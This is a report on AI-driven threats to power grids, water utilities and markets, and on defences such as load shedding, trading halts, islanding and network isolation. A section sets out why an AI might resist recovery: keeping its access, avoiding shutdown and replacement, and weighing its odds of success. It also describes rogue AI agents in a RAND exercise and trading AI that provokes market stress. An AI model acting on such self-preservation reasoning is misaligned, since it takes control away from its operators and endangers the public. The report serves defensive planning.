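Claude chose that target without prompting, but a person had set the intrusion's purpose, told Claude to explore the network, and was directing the attack. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from the water industry's security information-sharing body, concludes that AI shortens the time between a break-in and an attempt on a utility's controls, and lets people without industrial expertise make that attempt. Dragos cautioned in May, before OpenAI released the Astra models, that it had not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure in any real attack.

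There seems to be no public case in which an AI system, on its own initiative, prevented infrastructure from recovering. In the six months to mid-October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days, but Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions an "AI-powered hack" after which some of the British benefits department's online services were down for days. It doesn't give details of the AI's role or claim that the AI acted alone.

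### Why an AI might resist recovery

When a person directs the AI, as in Monterrey, that person's motive is reason enough for the AI to interfere with a recovery. An AI acting for itself would need its own reason, and according to a common argument, it could have one without wanting a blackout.

Suppose an AI pursues some goal over a long period. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running and keeps its access to computers and equipment. Now suppose it has caused a failure, either by accident or as a step towards its goal, and the operators suspect it. Besides restoring service, they will want to disconnect networks, wipe computers, reload clean software and give the AI's job to people or older automation. These steps would end the AI's access, so it has a reason to prevent them almost whatever its goal is.

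The first step of this argument is probably the most doubtful. Many AI systems work on an assigned task and stop when it is finished, and an AI that reliably accepted correction would have no reason to resist. Even an AI with lasting goals might do better by cooperating. Suppose it values keeping its full access at 100, a restricted role after the recovery at 30, and losing everything at 0. If a failed attempt to resist would leave it with nothing, resisting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is better than 30%. But if the operators plan to delete it even if it cooperates, even a tiny chance of success makes resisting worthwhile.

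The usual reply is that an AI needs electricity too. It runs in data centres that need power, cooling and replacement chips and other parts, and people still supply most of these. An AI that kept the grid down would lose its own power once the backup generators ran out of fuel. In the same example, if a damaged grid reduced the value of success from 100 to 40, the AI would prefer resisting to accepting a restricted role only if its chance of success were above 75%.

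This is a good argument against a long national blackout in the country where the AI runs. It is much weaker for a regional outage or an attack on a grid on another continent. It doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't value its own survival, or to one working for a person who doesn't care whether it survives. An AI could also misjudge the damage and cause a long outage when it meant to cause a short one.

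An AI could also let the power come back while preventing operators from rebuilding their control computers. If it were trying to protect its access, it would have more reason to interfere with network isolation or clean backups than with black-start generators. Defenders who expect only an attempt to keep the power off could miss such interference.

The only direct evidence on motive is signs that AI models sometimes exceed the limits people set for them, as OpenAI reported about a cyber test in the summer of 2026. This evidence does not show that they would resist a recovery.

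### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

If an AI did attack infrastructure for its own reasons, governments might not know at first that an AI was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times in 2025 to see how American officials might respond. In total, 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts played the president's senior national security advisers in two-hour discussions.

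In the first half of the RAND exercise, participants learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and control systems for water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. By then, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled, which were spreading through systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown. RAND assumed all of this, so the exercise is not evidence of how likely such an attack is.

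The participants' preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

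Real investigators could face the same problem, because an AI that breaks in with ordinary passwords and known techniques may leave much the same traces as a human intruder. This makes the lack of public cases a little less reassuring.

Many participants thought the country's existing capabilities would be inadequate. They wanted a way to quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, as well as backup systems to which critical infrastructure could be reset. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to coordinate a response. Spain's 2025 grid restart ran into communication failures even without an attacker.

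All four groups wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but they didn't know which systems those were, whether the government could shut them down selectively, or how much harm a shutdown would do. An attacker could exploit that uncertainty with a few visible intrusions, which might persuade a government to switch off far more equipment than the attacker had reached. Operators would then have to restart it without knowing which parts were safe.

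## Automatic protections with known triggers: load shedding and trading halts

Load shedding and trading halts start automatically when the frequency or the price crosses a threshold that engineers or regulators chose in advance, usually in a public rule. No one has to guess what to shut down during the emergency, as a government under attack may have to.

The main benefit of automatic load shedding is speed. North American grids run at 60 Hz. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) lists the settings used in Texas, where relays disconnect 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz, a total of 15% by 58.9 Hz and 25% by 58.3 Hz. At 57.5 Hz, generators disconnect immediately to avoid damage, which worsens the power shortage. If the frequency were falling by 1 Hz per second, it would drop from 59.3 Hz to 57.5 Hz in 1.8 seconds.

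A fixed rule also makes in advance a decision that people might delay because they may be reluctant to cut off customers or close a market. Stockton notes that North American grid operators who are short of power must shed load rather than risk a cascading failure. But an adversary can also count on that response. It can prepare a second attack for just after customers are cut off, or cross the threshold on purpose because it wants the response itself.

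### Hijacked appliances and load shedding

Three studies presented at the USENIX Security conference simulated an attacker taking control of many internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters, and using them to change electricity demand suddenly. The attacker would not need access to the grid's own computers.

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated sudden surges in electricity demand. In a nine-node model that loosely represents the western North American grid, a large surge made every generator disconnect in less than ten seconds. In a detailed 3,120-node model of the Polish grid, a small surge set off a cascade that disabled 263 lines and cut off 86% of demand. A surge could also undo a restart. When Soltan and colleagues split the nine-node grid into two islands, as operators might after a blackout, a surge blacked it out again because small islands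 have little inertia.

Huang and colleagues argued that these results left out much of the grid's protection. Relays normally shed load before generators disconnect, and a line can stay overloaded for a while before its relay opens the circuit breaker. In the nine-node model, load shedding prevented a blackout that a surge had caused without it. Relays disconnected 15% of demand, the frequency recovered, and an overloaded line returned to its safe range.

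They then simulated a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes, whose operator they agreed not to name. A small surge, the same size relative to demand as the one in the Polish model, triggered no protection. A much larger one caused the loss of 5% of demand, which stopped the frequency from falling. The largest surge split the grid into areas running at different frequencies, and the worst-hit area shed 25% of its load. The grid kept operating, but each area was more vulnerable to the next disturbance.

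Huang and colleagues suspect that the Polish model did not meet the N-1 rule to begin with. Texas, for example, kept at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case two nuclear units failed together, which is several times what a surge of the same relative size would require there. The objection is reasonable, but their own result also depends on real operators meeting the rule and setting their relays correctly. They acknowledge that some past blackouts began when a wrongly set device failed to act. Wrong settings were also common in Spain in 2025.

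Load shedding also protects only against falling frequency. When Huang and colleagues simulated a very large fall in demand, the frequency rose, and the grid had no equivalent first line of defence. Generators making up a quarter of the supply disconnected, after which the frequency settled near 60 Hz. Many were wind plants that provided no inertia, so losing them weakened the grid less than losing the same amount of conventional generation would have.

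An attacker could also try to exhaust load shedding by causing repeated swings. Reconnecting customers takes time because several companies have to coordinate, so the blocks available to shed might run out. However, each round of shedding also cuts power to some of the hijacked appliances. Huang and colleagues doubted that the attacker could keep going long enough but did not settle the question.

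Their attacker was strong but not very selective, controlling the same share of demand everywhere and switching it all at once. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022), in *MaDIoT 2.0*, simulated an attacker that used public market data to estimate which parts of the grid were closest to voltage collapse, and attacked only those parts. The paper's main model was a standard 39-node representation of the New England grid, with more kinds of protection than either earlier study included.

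Attacks spread across the whole model rarely caused a blackout, which supports Huang and colleagues, but the better-informed attacker succeeded much more often and needed fewer appliances. Shekari and colleagues scored each method on how reliably its attacks worked and how many opportunities it found. On the nine-node grid, the best of the new methods scored 93% and both earlier methods scored zero.

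Load shedding failed in these cases because it disconnected customers evenly across the grid, while the shortage was local. Even after total supply and demand balanced again, one area could still lack power because distant generators could not deliver enough over long lines. Shekari and colleagues changed the rule to shed load first where voltage was falling fastest. This made the attacks much less effective without disconnecting more customers overall, and the new rule also handled a set of ordinary faults. The researchers call for more testing against natural events, but the rule would also need testing against an attacker who knew it and tried to cause a misleading voltage drop somewhere else.

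Load shedding therefore looks robust against a large, indiscriminate surge but much less so against a smaller, well-placed one. How much less is hard to say, because neither study combined the realistic grid used by Huang and colleagues with the realistic attacker used by Shekari and colleagues.

### Making the trigger harder to reach

Operators can keep the load-shedding threshold public and make it harder to reach by improving the grid's ability to absorb disturbances. Maksud and Lakshminarayana tested this in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025), using a model of the British transmission grid released by its operator. Automatic load shedding in Britain begins at 48.8 Hz. Adding 400 MW of fast-responding batteries increased the demand surge needed to reach that threshold by about 39%, and adding 600 MW increased it by about 59%.

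The type of battery service also mattered. One type delivers full power once the frequency has moved 0.2 Hz from normal, and the other does so at 0.5 Hz. With 500 MW of the first type, a surge that would otherwise have triggered load shedding barely took the frequency outside its normal operating range. Both types raised the load-shedding limit by half.

The British model probably makes the grid look stronger than it will be, because it is based on a 2013 plan and assumes an inertia constant of 5 seconds for every conventional generator, while Britain's total inertia is declining. Maksud and Lakshminarayana also found that the same surge made the frequency change up to four times as fast in some places as in others, even though the lowest frequency was almost identical. A defence based only on the size of a surge could miss that difference.

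*Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* proposes leaving a margin on the lines too. Its algorithms choose how much each generator produces so that no line overloads immediately after any demand attack within a set limit. If lines can tolerate a short overload, operators can instead check in advance that they could clear the overload by adjusting the generators. The protection holds even if the attacker knows the plan, as long as the attack stays within the limit.

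All of this assumes that load shedding still works. Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* that many frequency controls and load-shedding schemes depend on communication networks. An attacker who caused the surge could also disable the response by disrupting those networks. A relay that measures frequency locally and acts on its own reading avoids that weakness.

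### Data centres as a source of sudden swings

Data centres can now cause very large changes in demand without anyone hijacking an appliance. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia led many of them to switch to backup power. Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that the grid lost roughly 3,000 MW of demand and its frequency spiked. PJM, which operates the grid there and across much of the eastern United States, says this was its largest event of the kind. Two earlier events, in July 2024 and February 2025, each involved about 1,500 MW.

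PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well inside the 30 minutes the standards allow, and used other equipment to bring the voltage down. The line's protection had worked normally. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that the data centres were too sensitive to voltage and disconnecting too early.

Switching to backup power is also an automatic protection with a fixed trigger. It makes sense for a single data centre, whose owner wants to protect expensive computers from a voltage dip. But if dozens of nearby data centres have similar settings, the same dip can disconnect them all, just as high voltage disconnected dozens of power plants in Spain. Because an ordinary fault is enough to trigger these disconnections, an adversary might cause a huge swing in demand without getting into any of the data centres.

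Load shedding does not help here because the problem is too little demand. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* reports that planners have traditionally prepared for large losses of generation rather than of demand. In a paper on its planned response, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2026), which sets the continent's grid reliability standards, said that planning studies had not predicted the losses of demand.

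In May 2026 NERC issued an alert with seven essential actions for grid companies, including work on how they model, monitor and protect these loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the swings happen within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". The most direct remedy is for data centres to stay connected through brief dips, or at least not all disconnect at once.

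A data centre can also make demand rise and fall repeatedly, because training a large AI model often alternates between intense computing, which uses more power, and waiting for data. *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) modelled a data centre that rents computers to many customers. When jobs with many different rhythms shared the load, demand varied by 12% of the average. The variation was 29% when three jobs with similar rhythms made up 40% of demand, although nobody had coordinated them. It reached 58% when a single job made up all the AI demand, and a site would look the same if an adversary controlled all of its AI work.

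With permission, the researchers tested a small version on one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers. They detected a voltage ripple of 0.2 volts in their laboratory about a kilometre away. This shows the effect can travel beyond the building, but a ripple that small is far from a threat to a grid. The more serious results come from simulations of a grid resembling Saudi Arabia's, in which large oscillations grew stronger because they pushed generator controls to their limits.

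Load shedding might never respond to such an oscillation, because demand keeps returning to its average and the frequency may not fall far enough to trigger it. Alexakis and colleagues propose watching a site's power use for unusual rhythms and retiming the jobs so that their peaks and troughs cancel out. This slows the computing somewhat, but the site's operator doesn't need to work out whether the cause was an attack or a coincidence.

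### Trading halts and the magnet effect

Stock exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current American rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The pause gives people time to check the news, raise cash and decide whether shares have become cheap enough to buy.

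Traders can see when the market is nearing the threshold for a halt, and those who need to sell that day and fear being locked in will sell before it, even at a worse price. Their sales push the market closer to the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a theoretical model that a halt rule could make prices more volatile and the threshold more likely to be reached. If only one of two linked markets halts, some of the trading and volatility can also move to the other.

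*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with optimistic and pessimistic investors, in which the optimists borrow to buy shares. Nobody wants to hold shares with borrowed money during a halt, because they can't sell if prices fall. The optimists therefore cut back as the market approaches the threshold for a halt, and the pessimists increasingly set the price. Volatility rises sharply just when the rule is supposed to calm the market. In the model, halts can still leave investors better off overall if much of the trading comes from mistaken beliefs.

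There is no adversary in either model. Ordinary traders looking after their own money are enough to produce the effect.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like a clear example. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies, and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the day the rule took effect, and again on 7 January, within the first half hour of trading. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

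The two thresholds were probably too close together. When trading resumed after the first halt, anyone still holding shares knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. But the currency was also weakening, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire, so the rule may have accelerated a decline that would have happened anyway.

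The American halts of March 2020 went much better. The S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, as the pandemic spread, but never reached the second threshold of 13%. It came closest on 16 March, when it closed down about 12%. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, its members had a stake in the system they were reviewing, and the Federal Reserve was intervening heavily at the time. Still, the gap of six percentage points between thresholds gave traders much less reason to rush to sell after the first halt.

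Evidence from ordinary trading is mixed too. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far each share's price could move in a day. Prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they did so near the lower limit. Fear of being unable to sell cannot explain the stronger effect near the upper limit.

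### Trading AI that profits from stress

An AI trading system could have a reason to push the market towards a halt. In its April 2025 report *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more autonomous models might learn that periods of stress bring more opportunities for profit, and then act to make such periods more likely. The people running a model might not intend or notice this.

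The committee was describing a possible risk that it had not observed. Simulations provide some evidence that trading systems can learn harmful strategies nobody gave them. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that simulated traders trained by trial and error could learn to act like a cartel without communicating or agreeing to do so. Their simplified market had no trading halts, so the result doesn't show whether such a system would learn to trigger one.

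The magnet effect would make that easier, because a trading system would not need to sell enough to move the whole market by 7%. If prices had already fallen 6%, frightened traders might do most of the remaining selling, and the system's own sales could look much like theirs. Several systems trained on the same history could also independently reach the same conclusion and sell at the same time.

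### Hiding or randomising the threshold

An exchange could make its trading halts harder to predict by keeping the threshold secret, but it would have to draw a new threshold regularly. Germany's Xetra exchange traditionally did not publish the price ranges that would interrupt trading in a share, and it ended the auction that followed an interruption at a random moment. An AI system with good records could quickly learn a fixed threshold, because each halt shows roughly where the threshold was and each large fall without a halt rules out some possible values.

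Randomising the threshold for a trading halt helps less than it might seem. Suppose one exchange picks its threshold each morning, with every value between 5% and 9% equally likely. Another sets a constant 25% chance of a halt for each percentage point the market falls beyond 5%. The table compares both with a known threshold of 7%.

| Further fall | Known threshold of 7% | Random threshold from 5% to 9% | Constant chance |
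|---|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 6% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| From 6% to 7% | 100% | 33% | 25% |
| From 7% to 8% | Already halted | 50% | 25% |
| From 8% to 9% | Already halted | 100% | 25% |

With a random threshold in a fixed range, traders still have more reason to hurry as prices fall, because a halt becomes more likely with every point. The constant chance of a halt removes that growing pressure but leaves a 32% chance that the market will fall 9% without a halt. Under both random rules, traders may also start selling earlier, since a halt can come any time after a 5% fall.

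A grid can't tolerate that kind of delay. In Texas, load shedding has to stop the frequency from falling to 57.5 Hz, where generators disconnect immediately, which leaves little room to vary the thresholds. Many companies also have to shed load in the right order, which is harder to coordinate and check if the settings keep changing. Keeping the thresholds secret doesn't protect against false frequency readings, because a low enough reading will cross any threshold.

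Hiding information about the grid's condition may be more useful than hiding the relay settings. When Shekari and colleagues added an average error of 5% to the public data on generation and demand, the performance of their best attack method fell by about 26%. They concluded that this would not be enough by itself. It would also make the data less accurate for electricity traders, who use it to decide what to buy and sell.

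A protection could also adapt to the attacker's actions. *Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* (2024) uses game theory to work out when voltage protection should act against a series of small, stealthy changes in demand. It claims to prove that the resulting policy will mitigate any such series, but the proof is for a given model of the grid, and a real grid changes as operators switch lines and generators start or stop. An adaptive rule is also harder for operators to predict, which could be dangerous during an ordinary fault.

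### When a known trigger survives

A public threshold can still work if the adversary would give up more to trigger it than it would gain. An attempt is worthwhile only when p × G is greater than C, where p is the chance that the attempt works, G is what the adversary gains from the response, and C is what it gives up to make the attempt.

Suppose a trading system would gain $100 million from a halt, but would lose $40 million by selling shares cheaply to push the market down one more point. If the system knows that this drop will trigger a halt, it expects to make $60 million. If regulators randomise the threshold so that the drop has only a 25% chance of triggering a halt, the system expects to lose $15 million and has no financial reason to try. But if panicking traders do most of the selling and the system's cost falls to $10 million, it expects to make $15 million even with the random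 threshold. Regulators would then do better to reduce the gain, for example by limiting large bets on a crash or taking back profits from manipulation.

What an adversary gains from load shedding depends on its goal. An adversary that wants a national blackout gets a much smaller power cut and loses some of its hijacked appliances, but it may succeed if it only wants to cut off some customers. Shedding load close to the disturbance may limit the wider damage, but it cannot prevent the local power cut that such an attacker wants.

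It is less certain how much an attacker loses when an attempt fails. Shekari and colleagues argue that failed attempts risk exposing the hijacked appliances, whereas Soltan and colleagues think households may notice nothing and grid operators can see only the total change in demand. Both could be right, since repeated failures would leave more evidence than a single attempt. An attacker would also probably lose less by failing if it could rent computing power instead of breaking into millions of homes.

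It may be close to zero for a trusted AI that already schedules a data centre's work or manages a large fleet of batteries. Such a system could cause a swing just by doing its job badly. The most useful protection in that case is a limit, set in equipment the AI cannot change, on how much load it can switch at once and how quickly.

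## Islanding and network isolation

When load shedding can't hold a grid together, operators can still try to save part of it by disconnecting that part. Islanding disconnects the power lines between one area and its neighbours, which keeps out swings in power, voltage and frequency. Network isolation cuts the data links between control systems and outside networks, which keeps out commands and malware.

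Islanding and network isolation cannot replace each other. Stockton points out that islanding does not stop malware from moving between utilities. An attacker who already controls equipment in two islands could black out both at once, even though no electricity passes between them. A utility with perfectly isolated computers is still exposed to every disturbance that arrives along its power lines.

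### Why most of the islands of 2003 collapsed

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began after power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and disconnected. Stockton describes what followed, drawing on the official US–Canada investigation. As power swings spread from the Midwest, New York, Ontario and New England separated from the rest of the eastern grid. Over the next three seconds, this northern area split into several smaller islands whose boundaries nobody had planned. Relays opened lines wherever the swings were severe enough, regardless of whether the area behind those lines could supply itself.

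Most of the islands went dark within minutes or seconds. Power stations kept disconnecting to protect their equipment, which left many islands short of generation. Load shedding cut demand, but often not by enough.

Suppose an area is using 10,000 MW and importing 3,000 MW of it when the lines open. With relay settings like those in Texas, load shedding can disconnect at most 25% of demand, or 2,500 MW. The island is still 500 MW short, and its frequency keeps falling until the generators disconnect too. With these relays, an area that was importing more than a quarter of its power can therefore survive only if its own generators can deliver extra power within seconds.

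Two islands lasted, one covering much of New England and the Canadian provinces of New Brunswick and Nova Scotia, and the other in western New York, around the hydroelectric plants at Niagara Falls. Both survived because generation happened to be close to demand. Quebec also kept its power, because only direct-current links connect it to its neighbours and the power swings could not cross them.

Grid operators run simulations to find out where their grid is likely to break apart. An adaptive adversary with a good enough model could do the same, then choose which lines to attack so that the resulting islands are badly out of balance. A NERC study cited by Stockton found that many unplanned islands would not match the areas that operators normally manage, so it might be unclear who was in charge of an island in the few minutes when it could still be saved.

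### Planned islands for the United States

In a study published by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Stockton proposes drawing island boundaries in advance. The United States has 64 balancing authorities, each matching generation to demand in its own area. Their staff already know the equipment, and only a few lines connect each area to the next. The grid would normally stay connected, but if a disastrous attack were imminent or under way, operators would open those lines and split the mainland into about a dozen large islands.

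The islands can't follow the existing areas exactly, because some are too small and PJM is too large. The Florida peninsula has ten areas, and one of them, Gainesville, serves less than 2% as much demand as the state's largest utility. A small island has little inertia and few spare generators, so the plan would merge Florida's ten areas into one. Florida already has an automatic scheme that separates the peninsula from the eastern grid in a severe disturbance. PJM serves 67 million people, and a cascade could spread a long way inside an island of that size. Splitting it up is difficult because some parts produce much less energy than they use. The District of Columbia, for example, uses about 83 times as much as it produces.

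The usual alternative is a microgrid, a small local network with its own generators that can run a hospital or a military base when the main grid fails. The country has about 700. New ones cost $2.1 million to $4 million per megawatt on average, depending on the type, so building them for every essential service would be expensive. There are more than 148,000 public water systems alone. Large islands would use power stations and lines that already exist.

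They would also leave some customers without power. California imports more electricity than any state except Virginia, and an island with the proposed boundaries would never have enough for everyone. Its managers would have to ration it, presumably supplying hospitals, water systems and major military bases first and cutting off many homes for as long as the emergency lasted. In very hot or cold weather, some people could die.

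Grid managers interviewed for the study objected more generally that neighbours are their main source of help. One said that islanding "goes totally against" what makes a grid resilient. Some also called the risk of lawsuits from disconnected customers a showstopper.

The 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States provides evidence both for and against islanding. As the blackout spread, the Long Island utility disconnected from Consolidated Edison in New York City, in what federal investigators called "a fruitless effort to save itself". Long Island still lost power, and Consolidated Edison lost the electricity that Long Island had been sending. Consolidated Edison stayed connected to the rest of the state and might have avoided the blackout if it had separated. The investigators concluded that operators should not separate too quickly and that neighbouring utilities should agree in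 advance on when to do it.

### Separating on grid conditions

Relays on the boundary lines could open automatically when the grid reaches a dangerous condition. This would give operators as long as possible to save the whole grid, and nobody would split it because of a mistaken intelligence report.

But it is hard to find a condition that triggers islanding neither too late nor too often. Steve Naumann, a former transmission executive at the power company Exelon, warned that frequency might not fall far enough to trigger the relays before a cascade began. In the Iberian blackout it fell too late. Relays could watch for swings in power and voltage instead, but they would have a fraction of a second to distinguish a severe swing that the grid can survive from one that it can't. A needless separation would disturb the neighbouring areas as well. Ideally all the islands in a region would separate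 at the same moment, but grid coordinators use widely differing methods to judge whether a cascade is about to run out of control.

Operators could make the islanding decision themselves if they had time and could trust their instruments. In 2003 the alarm and control systems stopped working properly at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where that year's blackout started, and nobody in its control room realised for more than an hour. That failure was accidental, but an attacker could deliberately freeze the displays, or show normal readings until the cascade started, when operators would have only seconds to decide.

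False readings can also trigger unnecessary islanding, as they can with load shedding. A fake power swing at a boundary relay could make the relay split a healthy grid.

### Separating on warning

The other option is to separate the grid into islands before the attack begins. Under American law the president can declare a grid security emergency when an attack on the grid is imminent, and the energy secretary can then order grid companies to take any measures the secretary thinks necessary. Stockton argues that this power would cover separation into islands.

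A separation on warning does not depend on the grid's sensors, and operators could carry it out slowly. They could start coal plants that need more than 12 hours to warm up, bring lines and generators back from maintenance, and confirm which connections to open. Just before separating, islands that import power would gradually shed load and reduce their imports. Otherwise their neighbours would suddenly have more power than they could use, and the resulting high voltage and frequency could disconnect generators.

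An adversary could fake the warning, making an attack look imminent so that the government itself disconnects millions of customers. It could also fake the order to separate the grid, for example by convincingly imitating an official's voice, or block a real order. A president who knows how much damage separation does may hesitate until the cascade has started. One former regulator had the opposite worry, that a president could break up the grid "on a whim" with a social media post.

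Stockton thinks China would have good reason not to fake a warning, because the United States might respond with much more than islanding. This is plausible for a government with a country to defend, but less reassuring if the adversary is an AI system acting for itself, which may have no territory to threaten and could make its preparations look like China's. RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise assumed that investigators would need about a week to find out that AI agents were responsible.

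The decision to separate is especially easy to manipulate because the two possible mistakes have such different costs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless separation would cost $10 billion and failing to separate before a real attack would cost $200 billion. If q is the probability that the attack is real, separating is the better choice when q × 200 is greater than (1 − q) × 10, or when q is above about 5%. An adversary could therefore prompt a needless separation by raising the estimate of q from 1% to 6%, without convincing anyone that an attack is likely.

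Issuing orders in stages makes this kind of deception less useful to an adversary. Starting extra generators is fairly cheap, so a government can do it on weak evidence, and an adversary gains little by provoking it. The government can then demand better evidence before taking the last and most harmful step. Preparing early also shortens the delay before that step if the evidence arrives.

Stockton favours using both triggers, with warning as the main one and grid conditions as a fallback. He accepts that this will sometimes break up a grid that operators could have saved. Adding a second trigger makes it harder for an adversary to block separation but also easier to cause it falsely. Suppose an adversary has a 20% chance of blocking each trigger and a 20% chance of setting each off falsely, with all these chances independent. With both triggers, its chance of blocking separation falls from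 20% to 4%, but its chance of causing a false separation rises from 20% to 36%. Whether the second trigger is worth adding depends on the adversary's goal. One that wants a national blackout would prefer the grid to stay connected, while one that only wants to cause expensive disruption would be satisfied with islanding.

### Attacks on the islands themselves

Opening the boundary lines does not remove an attacker who is already inside an island. The main danger is a flaw that many islands share. Stockton cites an industry survey in which more than 85% of utilities relied on inverters (the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid) from companies with ties to the Chinese government and military, all of them remotely accessible. An attacker who used one flaw to disrupt every island at once would cause much the same damage as a cascade, without anything spreading along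 the power lines. Adding more islands does not protect against this kind of common-cause failure.

Early drafts of the study called for building the islands around solar panels and batteries. The final version relies mainly on large power stations, because they provide inertia and must meet enforceable federal security standards. Small installations fall under state rules, which are much weaker and vary widely.

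Large stations also depend on fuel from outside. New England gets half its electricity from gas-fired plants, and few pipelines serve them. An attack on the pipelines could leave a New England island short of generation even if its power stations were untouched. Islands near the Pennsylvania gas fields, or in the southern part of the Midwest operator's territory, would be safer because they have many pipelines and local gas production.

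An island also cannot ignore its small generators, because together they supply too much of its power. The businesses that run them often have little or no expertise in cyber security, and joint planning for how to respond to an attack is only beginning. Coordinating with these businesses requires working data links. An island has to balance supply and demand without its neighbours, so it needs more information from the equipment inside it, but network isolation may cut off some of that information.

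### Running for months without outside networks

In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative that asks infrastructure operators to prepare for a long period of network isolation. It asks them to decide which customers they must keep serving and to plan to do so safely for "weeks to months", according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that vendor support, remote monitoring and cloud-hosted tools may all be unavailable during that time.

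A more detailed guide followed on 28 July. CISA (2026) announced it jointly with the FBI, the Australian government's cyber security centre and other international partners. The Australian version, by ASD's ACSC (2026), asks each operator to identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver its service, record every connection to them, and build points where staff can cut those connections. It illustrates a gradual disconnection with an invented electricity transmission company:

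1. The company stops staff who work remotely from reaching the OT network.
2. It stops remote access from its own premises too.
3. It cuts all connections between OT and its other networks.
4. It cuts the less important connections between its own OT network and those of its peers.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each step. The early steps cause fairly little disruption, so it can take them on a vague warning, much like the staged orders for islanding. But the later steps need to come quickly if the threat is an AI system as fast as the one in Booz Allen's factory test. An adversary that knew the triggers could stay below them until it was ready. ASD's ACSC advises keeping an offline paper copy of the plan, which is useful when the network is down. Keeping every other copy off networks that an attacker might read would help keep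 the plan secret.

### Hidden dependencies

A control system may stop working after isolation because of an unnoticed dependency on the office network or the internet. ASD's ACSC lists many such dependencies, including shared servers and storage, backups, and the services that check identities, translate network names, issue security certificates and synchronise clocks. If a control room's computers check passwords against a server in the office network, for example, cutting the link could lock out the operators. TechInformed reports that software licences can also be an obstacle. A program that regularly confirms its licence with the vendor may stop working once it can't reach the vendor's server.

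Some of these failures take a long time to appear. A security certificate might have 60 days left when isolation begins, so everything works until the third month. A clock that drifts by half a second a day will be 45 seconds out after 90 days, which could make it hard to compare records from different sites or work out the order of events in an attack. ASD's ACSC recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only one or a few may miss some dependencies. A test that lasts an afternoon could also easily miss these slow failures.

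An adversary could exploit such a dependency without reaching the control systems. It would break into the office network, make its presence obvious, and wait for the operators to disconnect the control systems from that network. Disconnecting would itself cause an outage if the controls failed without their identity service.

Isolation also becomes riskier the longer it lasts. Staff have to carry data in and out on memory sticks, which may be infected, and the machines that scan those sticks may no longer receive updates. Known software flaws go unrepaired, and outside specialists can see less of what is happening. During a national crisis, many operators would also compete for the same fuel, chemicals and repair teams. A patient attacker could therefore wait until these problems forced the operators to reconnect.

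### Why separation by settings is weak

The cheapest way to keep two networks apart is to leave them on the same equipment and change its settings. For example, a virtual local area network (VLAN) lets one switch carry office traffic and control traffic while keeping them logically separate. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre rates such controls as "minimally effective" and accepts them only as a temporary measure.

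Anyone who can change a switch's settings can remove the separation between networks. An attacker who takes over the switch's management system can rejoin the networks with a new instruction, and an honest mistake can have the same effect. The guide raises similar doubts about newer systems in which a central program translates an operator's policy into settings for many devices, since an adversary may be able to exploit the gap between what the policy requires and what the devices do. Such a program could also let an attacker remove the separation at many sites at once.

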